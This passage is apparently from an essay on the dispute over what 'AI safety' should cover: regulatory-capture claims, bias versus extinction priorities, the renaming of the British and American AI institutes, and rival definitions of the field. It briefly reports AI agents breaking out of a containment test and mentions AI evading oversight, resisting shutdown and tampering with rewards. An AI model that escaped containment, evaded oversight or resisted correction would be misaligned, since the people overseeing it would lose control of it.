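But many of the people who warn about extinction blame the companies. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". It is hard to read this as an attempt to protect his former employers. Franzen himself disagrees with Coxon about extinction and worries more that people will use AI to oppress and kill each other.

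In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the advertising theory is wrong because experts with no ties to the big AI companies are just as worried. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Brauner and Chan make the same point about the 2023 statement, which was signed mostly by academics outside the industry.

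Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave these warnings before they had companies to advertise, and that this would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot. He thinks regulatory capture is the most popular version of the theory.

Alexander gives good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the fear, but it is weaker against Calo, who never claimed that most of the signatories were lying. A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement, just as a doctor who honestly recommends a drug can help to sell it. Showing that this happens would require evidence that customers or investors spent more because of the warnings. Jacobin observes that talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business", but business might have done equally well without it. The warnings can also hurt the companies, since the non-profit groups that sued them in November quoted executives' own words against them.

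A sharper argument applies only to the executives who signed the 2023 statement. The day after it was published, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if these executives really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. None of them did. An executive could answer that a less careful rival would carry on, which is a reason to ask everyone to slow down together, but an executive who didn't want to stop would give the same answer.

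### Who decides what counts as the worst case

The people who define the danger also tend to resemble each other. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, led a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* arguing that existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from threats that are already here. A biased algorithm looks trivial compared with the end of humanity, and Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that this kind of catastrophe "sells too well".

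In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker says that most people in the technology industry needn't worry that a sexist algorithm will turn them down for a job or that a racist one will keep them in prison. The industry's leaders are overwhelmingly white men without disabilities, and Jecker thinks this affects what they notice. Jecker also objects to letting them lead public debates about ethics, because they have a financial interest and no ethics training. The paper cites a Stanford analysis which found that authors from industry produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics between 2014 and 2022. If so, the industry's influence is a wider problem than the extinction story, because it also extends to the study of fairness and privacy.

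The *Nature* editors suggested that governments invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people from communities it has harmed or might harm, to discussions such as Britain's coming summit. Marginal Revolution called this "the standard lameness". The hospital software case gives their suggestion some support, because people who have trouble seeing a doctor might have been quicker to ask whether medical bills are a good measure of illness.

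Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office, developed the argument that July in the *Science* essay *AI safety on whose terms?* *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar's summary on his laboratory's website, opposes a narrowly technical approach and calls for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. An engineer might repair the hospital software by changing what it predicts, while a sociotechnical researcher would also ask why the health system spent less on Black patients and who decided to buy the software.

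Lazar and Nelson wanted this approach for future dangers as well as current ones. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes their argument that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy from people who use technology to gain power and profit. People who advise governments still use Lazar and Nelson's essay, and Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites it.

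Writers on the global South say that an even smaller group defines the worst case. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that people's idea of the worst case depends on what they take intelligence to be, so someone who thinks in terms of Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, will imagine a different one from an American AI developer. Their less dramatic worst case is that rich countries and companies write all the rules, and everyone else has to live with systems built on foreign assumptions. They cite African scholars who fear that gendered chatbots will bring new expectations of women to African communities, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights.

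Gwagwa and Mollema describe their paper as mainly conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) offers some evidence on whose stories go untold, from interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought public stories about AI were too extreme, with AI either solving everything or taking over. They said stories about ordinary uses, such as cooking, gardening and care for the elderly, were missing, and blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies for wanting attention. But the study recorded these experts' beliefs about the stories and didn't count the stories themselves.

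An unrepresentative group can still be right about a danger. Astronomers are an unusual group, and people still take their asteroid warnings seriously. The argument is stronger as a warning about which other dangers such a group will overlook. The argument also fits 2026 less well than 2023, because the people warning about superintelligence now include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a contributor to the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal.

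### Small harms that add up

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it is a mistake to separate the two sets of concerns, because the harms that worry Gebru could build up into the kind of disaster that worries Hinton.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive", because humanity ends or its future is ruined in a single event, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine taking over. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, AI causes many smaller disruptions that reinforce each other and gradually make society more fragile. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single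 emission does much damage.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

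One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This only partly answers the objection, because although the pandemic showed that disruption spreads fast, most economies recovered within a few years.

Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many small effects. Kasirzadeh thinks regulators could at least watch for warning signs in each part of the economy and share what they find, as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole banking system. This would go alongside central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on the rules against spreading nuclear weapons.

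If Kasirzadeh is right, people who fear extinction have their own reason to care about surveillance and lost jobs, and the two camps can share some of their work. But that reason is stronger for some harms than for others. Cyberattacks and wars do most of the damage in the 2040 story, while biased hospital software would hardly change the ending. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. A Dutch parent wrongly accused of fraud might also feel that the accusation matters whether or not it makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.

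### Transformation without a superintelligence at the centre

In 2023 some critics also argued that AI was too weak to be a threat. Bender and Hanna compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and denied that chatbots could reason. Calo saw no obvious path from the systems of the time to one that could get around every effort to contain it. Both claims have held up poorly. AI has since become very good at problems whose answers are easy to check, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test meant to contain them. But the critics' complaint about priorities doesn't depend on AI being weak, and some of them now make it while expecting AI to become very powerful.

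Arvind Narayanan, who helped write the reply to the extinction statement, is one of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, he and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world, and stop treating it like a separate species. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a new research organisation that studies how advanced AI will change society and what might slow it down.

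Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that even a capable AI would face in doing so. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously. They expect superintelligence to overcome regulations, habits and slow-moving organisations. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they put nearly all their effort into slowing AI down.

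People with the opposite view see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues think this can go too far, citing resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They want to take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for instance, an enthusiast may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic but ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

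They don't dismiss the dangers either. They call alignment one defence among several and say the most neglected is "resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand whatever AI does. That gives them some common ground with Kasirzadeh and lets them study lost jobs and other present harms without first settling whether a superintelligence will kill everyone.

Their position depends on these obstacles remaining, and AI that could improve itself might overcome them. Kapoor and colleagues tested that possibility by asking AI agents to do open-ended research, which has no answer to check. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the people who expect a superintelligence will have a stronger case, though doctors would still need to give a new drug to volunteers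 and wait to see its effects.

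## The case that safety is a pretext, and the official move from safety to security

Researchers who worry about biased software usually want governments to regulate AI more, but other critics distrust the word "safety" because they expect governments to use it to justify too much regulation. These critics include technology investors, programmers who publish AI models for anyone to use, and members of the Trump administration. They say that fear of a catastrophe helps large companies shut out small ones and gives people in power an excuse to police AI output. They also argue that slowing AI down leads to deaths.

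### Who could afford a licence

In May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety rules. Governments license airlines and nuclear power stations for similar safety reasons. But in the classic account of regulatory capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out.

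If the tests, security and lawyers needed for a licence cost $30 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3% of it and face fewer rivals. A start-up that had raised $20 million couldn't afford to apply. Customers would have fewer products to choose from and would probably pay more. The public would gain if the agency kept a dangerous model off the market, but not if it only kept out cheap models.

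Publishers of open models might fare even worse than start-ups under safety rules. They release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter the model. An agency can order a company to switch off a model running on its own computers, but nobody can switch off all the copies that other people have downloaded. A rule requiring every model to have an off switch would therefore in effect ban open models.

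Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, attacked such proposals in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the campaign against AI risk to the one that led America to ban alcohol in 1920. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drink ruined lives, while bootleggers profited from it because they no longer had to compete with legal shops. In Andreessen's version, the people who sincerely fear superintelligence are the Baptists and the heads of some large AI companies are the bootleggers. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation that autumn.

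This argument is better than the claim that AI companies invented the fear, because it works even if nearly everyone giving the warning is sincere. But the accusers had interests too. Licensing requirements could have hurt the start-ups Andreessen's firm invests in, and LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models.

The companies' lobbying is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen's firm, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic, after winning some changes, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

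The following year Anthropic supported a milder Californian law on publishing safety plans. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei replied that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore seems unlikely to shut out start-ups unless later laws lower that limit.

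Big companies may favor regulation in general but dislike most specific rules. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules to California's, and a company may well expect to have more influence over rules it proposed itself. That is a good reason to read such proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that every safety rule is a pretext.

The United States never introduced the licence. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using this scheme to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also lets developers and officials choose together which partners get early access, so even a voluntary scheme can favour some businesses over others.

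A licence would also do less now than it might have in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. An American agency couldn't stop people elsewhere from downloading them. A supporter of licensing could answer that a few months is long enough to fix a lot of vulnerable software.

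### The price of waiting

Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented was "a form of murder".

If AI would help to find a drug that saves 50,000 people a year, a two-year pause would lead to 100,000 deaths. Nobody can identify the people who died because of a delay, so regulators may worry too little about them. But these numbers are as invented as anyone's probability of extinction, and the number of deaths depends on the length of the delay. Thirty days of government testing would lead to about 4,000 deaths, if it delayed the drug at all. People who fear extinction can also answer that it would be far worse than a late drug, because humanity would survive the delay.

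### The charge of political bias

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, and may use the word "safety" both for refusing to explain how to make nerve gas and for refusing to write an insulting joke. Many conservatives thought refusals like the second reflected Silicon Valley's politics.

Critics got a strong example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini system drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943, which looked to them like propaganda. Google apologised and temporarily stopped Gemini from drawing people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. This was an accident by the definition in *Concrete Problems*, since nobody intended the result and it came from poor design.

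Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". On 11 February, Vice President J. D. Vance repeated this message at a summit in Paris hosted by the leaders of France and India.

Vance opened by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier summit. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He suggested that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the company. He also mentioned image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black.

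At the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance promised that America would "never restrict our citizens' right to free speech" (AP, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025). He also called content moderation "authoritarian censorship" and refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his address as a rejection of cautious European regulation that limits speech.

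Vance accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate. He argued about who gains from worry about extinction and what governments should discuss instead. He didn't discuss whether a superintelligence might kill people, so his speech didn't answer the case for that worry.

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his government's standard of ideological neutrality. The government may choose what it buys, like any customer, but the order gives companies that want government contracts a reason to adjust their chatbots' opinions to suit officials. Vance's side had accused its opponents of encouraging the same thing.

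Later hosts dropped "safety" from the summits' titles for their own reasons, not because of Vance. They preferred words that sounded more useful to business and development. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023, and France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" before Trump won re-election. India, which wanted more attention to what AI could do for poorer countries, held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

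### Britain changes one word

Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because its government thought the text was too weak on national security. Three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

Britain had founded the institute at the time of its summit to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stresses chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It introduces a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

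In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They had a point, since the original aims already covered the use of AI to make weapons and the possible loss of control of a superintelligence, as Meyer (2025) notes in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. But the government had also promised to study bias, and now it ruled that out.

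The announcement did not mention loss of control, but Kyle raised it in a statement to Parliament ten days later. Citing the international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks.

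The loss of bias work upset people in AI ethics, as The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford helped to found, raised a different objection, to the UK institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. It warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that advanced AI models have security weaknesses and can endanger the armed forces that rely on them.

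### America changes the name twice

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up to test AI models and write guidance on issues including dangerous capabilities, discrimination by algorithms and the labelling of AI-made content. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with the institute's research partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

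The new name was apparently not settled even then. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan to keep "safety" in the name and a draft announcement that left the institute's duties largely the same. The following week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". This was odd, since national security was the main justification for the tests he kept. CAISI would lead evaluations of AI, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign systems, compare American AI with rivals' AI, and guard American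 companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. FedScoop thought the centre's main role was "more or less the same". According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought so too, and welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The testing survived, but Carvao's reading now looks stronger than it did at first. In March, NIST (2026) presented CAISI's five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries.

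| Concern | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Out since February 2025 | Out since June 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Still in | Still in |
| Cyberattacks | Still in | Still in |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | More prominent since 2025 | Not on the task list |
| Humans losing control of AI | Still in | Not on the task list |
| Competition with foreign AI | Not a stated focus | New in 2025 |

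The second American change came on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This made Bostrom's term for a machine that might end humanity the government's word for AI in general. The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition.

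The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the centre's 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The listed duties still do not include keeping a superintelligence under control.

### Both institutes in late 2026

By late 2026 the two governments' positions differed widely. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider legal protections against AI systems that evade human oversight. They also wanted a way to report near misses, and plans for incidents in which AI agents spread damage faster than officials usually respond.

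On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted the G20 countries to reach a deal in 2027. The AI Security Institute, which had dropped "safety" from its name, was warning him about losing control of AI, the danger most closely associated with that word. It had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

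The institute's weakness is that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. In September the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that it can no longer take that access for granted.

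The American centre is worse off. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head, after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned within months. It has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

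Some critics fear that the centre may now soften its findings to please the technology industry. That would be regulatory capture without any licence or safety rule, in an office the administration had reformed to free companies from regulation. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. OpenAI has asked for more support for the centre, perhaps out of public spirit, a wish for a friendly examiner, or both.

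The centre has kept working. By 5 December NIST had announced its guidance on preparing for incidents while companies train and test AI, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped in July. It was also asking for comments on a draft about "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives someone attempting a task such as making a weapon. The administration has also moved back towards testing in other ways. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that June's executive order showed the administration had discovered "the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the testing scheme under that order in August but had still not published it in September.

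### Did opponents merge bias and extinction to dismiss both?

Some people who fear extinction say their opponents lumped them together with researchers on racial and sexual bias to dismiss both groups as "woke". The two groups were unlikely to have conspired, since they had spent years arguing with each other.

Governments and AI companies helped opponents of AI safety by treating bias and catastrophic risks together, and an outsider could reasonably have concluded that it was all one project. The British government put bias and the loss of human control into one mission in 2023, and the Biden administration assigned its institute to work on both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. AI companies used similar training to stop chatbots from making racist remarks and from helping with weapons. But a chatbot's politics have no bearing on whether it can help somebody make nerve gas, so a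 person who dislikes rules about bias still needs a separate reason to oppose rules about weapons.

Both governments kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks and dropped the work on discrimination. AI ethics researchers therefore lost more from the new names than people who fear extinction did, at least in Britain. Dropping that work is also hard to justify on the administration's own terms, because conservatives complain that chatbots lean left, and measuring whether they do is work on bias.

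## The dispute over what AI safety should cover

While governments were taking "safety" out of the names of their institutes, researchers were arguing about what the word should cover. Some want a single field of AI safety that covers every harm from AI, including both bias and extinction. Others want a separate name for preventing extinction, because they think "AI safety" now means too many things to be useful.

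Even people close to the subject can find the terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety" confusing. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that only months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Aaronson then learned that the two communities "despise each other", and compared them to the rival rebel groups in a Monty Python film.

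### One field for every harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make the most detailed case for a single field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions:

- On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems, and otherwise it doesn't.
- On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophes that future AI systems might cause.
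- On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. A project belongs if it uses that discipline's methods, such as listing the ways a system could fail, estimating how likely each failure is, and suggesting how to reduce the risk.

Whether each of these four projects counts as AI safety depends on what the term covers. An auditor checks whether a hiring program rejects women more often than equally qualified men. An engineer tests whether a self-driving car still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it. A mathematician proves that machines with many different goals would all resist being switched off. A lawyer drafts a law that requires a licence to train any model using more than a certain amount of computing power.

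| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses engineers' methods |
| Robustness test | Yes | Only if the lesson carries over to dangerous future systems | Yes |
| Proof about goal-seeking agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licensing law | Yes | Yes, if it aims to prevent a catastrophe | No |

Only the Safety Conception, the broadest of the three definitions, accepts all four, which may make it look too inclusive. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it still excludes a lot of work on the ethics of AI. It would not cover whether a tax office has any right to let software judge people, which is a question about legitimate power, or compensation for the Dutch families whom such software wrongly accused, which is a matter of justice. It would also exclude a project to give citizens new forms of political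 representation through AI, because the project tries to do good, not to prevent harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers already profess the Safety Conception but don't apply it. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative concept, which determines what they apply a word to. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then added that it was "particularly concerned with existential risks". Similarly, a researcher may agree that safety means preventing harm and still regard a study of biased hiring as outside the field.

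A later survey of the field by D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, may be another example. It defines AI safety as "mitigating the harms caused by AI systems". The approaches named in its abstract are giving AI human values, supervising AI that is more capable than its designers, understanding how models work, and making sure that powerful AI accepts being shut down. Some of this might help with bias, but the list hardly describes the work of someone who audits hiring software.

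### Why they prefer the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by how well it explains why typical AI safety projects belong to one field, and by how much it helps to reduce the harm that AI does.

They argue that a proof about power-seeking machines and a program that detects unusual inputs belong to the same field because both aim to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception explains this badly, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A chatbot, for example, can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception would exclude the proof, although such theoretical work is central to the field. They conclude that any narrower definition than theirs would cut useful connections, and any wider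 one would group projects that have nothing in common.

To examine how the definitions affect efforts to reduce harm, they imagine three research communities, each using one definition. Under the Safety Conception, people rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows how to prevent it. Under the Catastrophic Conception, a good method for catching biased software ranks last, however well it works. Two papers could report the same experiment on an existing model, and only the one that connected it to future superintelligence would count as safety research.

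Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would not have to neglect extinction. Work on extinction would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that other work would prevent more. They want research on social harms and on catastrophes to appear at the same conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They say their argument applies to any separate field for existential risk, whatever its name.

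The argument about explanation is better than the argument about harm, in which they compare an ideally run broad field with narrow fields they assume to be flawed. A broad name doesn't make anyone rank projects by merit, and a broad field could just as easily spend its money on whatever is easiest to publish. They also write as though no one else will study a harm that AI safety ignores. Hospitals have separate departments for cancer and heart disease, and heart patients don't suffer for it. Separate fields for bias and extinction could work just as well if both got money and attention.

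### What researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, use evidence about published research to defend a broad view of AI safety. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who described how small harms might add up to an existential catastrophe. The two searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and ended the search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or dealt with one very specific use.

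The largest group of papers covered noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training pictures that make a program learn badly. The next largest covered the lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and systems that nobody can understand. The smallest of the eight groups covered machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included some papers on extinction. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which summarises the review, only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

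Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and power stations safer. They see three drawbacks in presenting it as an effort to prevent human extinction. Researchers with other reasons to care about safety may feel excluded, the public may think the field studies only extinction, and people who doubt that AI will kill everyone may come to oppose safety measures in general.

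Their method may understate how often AI safety research concerns extinction. Someone who studies mislabelled pictures may want a "robust" program without regarding the work as AI safety. The review also leaves out online forums and most preprints (papers released before a journal has accepted them), where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that people who fear superintelligence do much of their writing. The search terms didn't include "bias" or "fairness" either, so the review can't show how large a part those subjects play. It does show that many researchers were making AI more reliable for reasons that had little to do with extinction, but it doesn't settle what people mean when they call their own work AI safety.

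### A name for preventing extinction

Some people who feared extinction also wanted broader language. In 2017 a writer on an online forum proposed talking less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". The term would cover small accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a household robot cooking the cat when told to cook something for dinner, as well as enormous ones, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Sceptics would then disagree only about how large accidents could get. Officials who feared ridicule for mentioning superintelligence could talk about accidents in general, and the biggest would come up naturally.

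Other forum members saw several problems. Researchers might agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of cars, and their agreement would then be worthless. The word "accident" also suggests that a machine has briefly stopped working normally, whereas a superintelligence might destroy humanity by working exactly as its makers had specified. One member recalled that chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology when that was fashionable, and expected computer science departments to do the same with AI safety once there was money in it. Students who opened a journal of AI safety wouldn't know whether to expect clumsy robots or the alignment problem. The member who made the proposal replied that unpopular work on superintelligence was more likely to get money if it shared a name with popular work.

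Three years later Andrew Critch, at Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the University of Montreal, chose a narrower term, "existential safety". In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they wrote that they knew of no technical research plan that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought one reason was that most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those. *Concrete Problems*, for example, had used a cleaning robot to explain its research.

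By "existential safety" they meant safety from human extinction in particular. They could have included every global catastrophe, but extinction is more concrete, and nearly everyone agrees that preventing it is important. They explained how it relates to the neighbouring subjects:

- The AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence.
- Solutions to ordinary safety problems, such as car crashes, might also work on far more powerful AI. If they didn't, they could give people a false sense of security.
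- Fairness and accountability are often not safety problems at all, because they needn't involve physical danger. They could still become matters of survival if AI gained enough influence over the world, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public today.

Critch and Krueger therefore expected to work with people in ordinary safety and ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini look at what a project aims to do, whereas Critch and Krueger asked whether it could make extinction less likely, even if the people doing it had never thought about extinction. They assessed 29 lines of research this way and also described how each might do harm. Critch's later *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* assessed whole areas of AI research by how much they might help. A narrow goal has the advantage of letting researchers admit that respectable safety work may do nothing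 to prevent extinction.

Others have also used the name "AI existential safety", though not always with the same meaning. Burden et al. call their chapter a history of "AI Existential Safety". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers extinction and existential catastrophes that people survive. It also includes, as research of this kind, a paper arguing that the field has chosen the wrong technical problems.

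Yudkowsky came up with a blunter name, "AI notkilleveryoneism". *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) describes it as an attempt to find a name that nobody else could take over, after people with smaller concerns had taken over "AI safety" and then "AI alignment". That account leaves out that people who feared extinction had themselves helped broaden "safety". The new name was clear, and makers of self-driving cars would have no reason to adopt it, but Landau-Taylor reports that it didn't catch on even among the people it described. It also sounds like a joke, and it is hard to imagine a government naming an institute after it.

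### Which definition is easier to abuse

Each camp worries that the other's definition helps companies to look safer than they are, a practice known as safetywashing.

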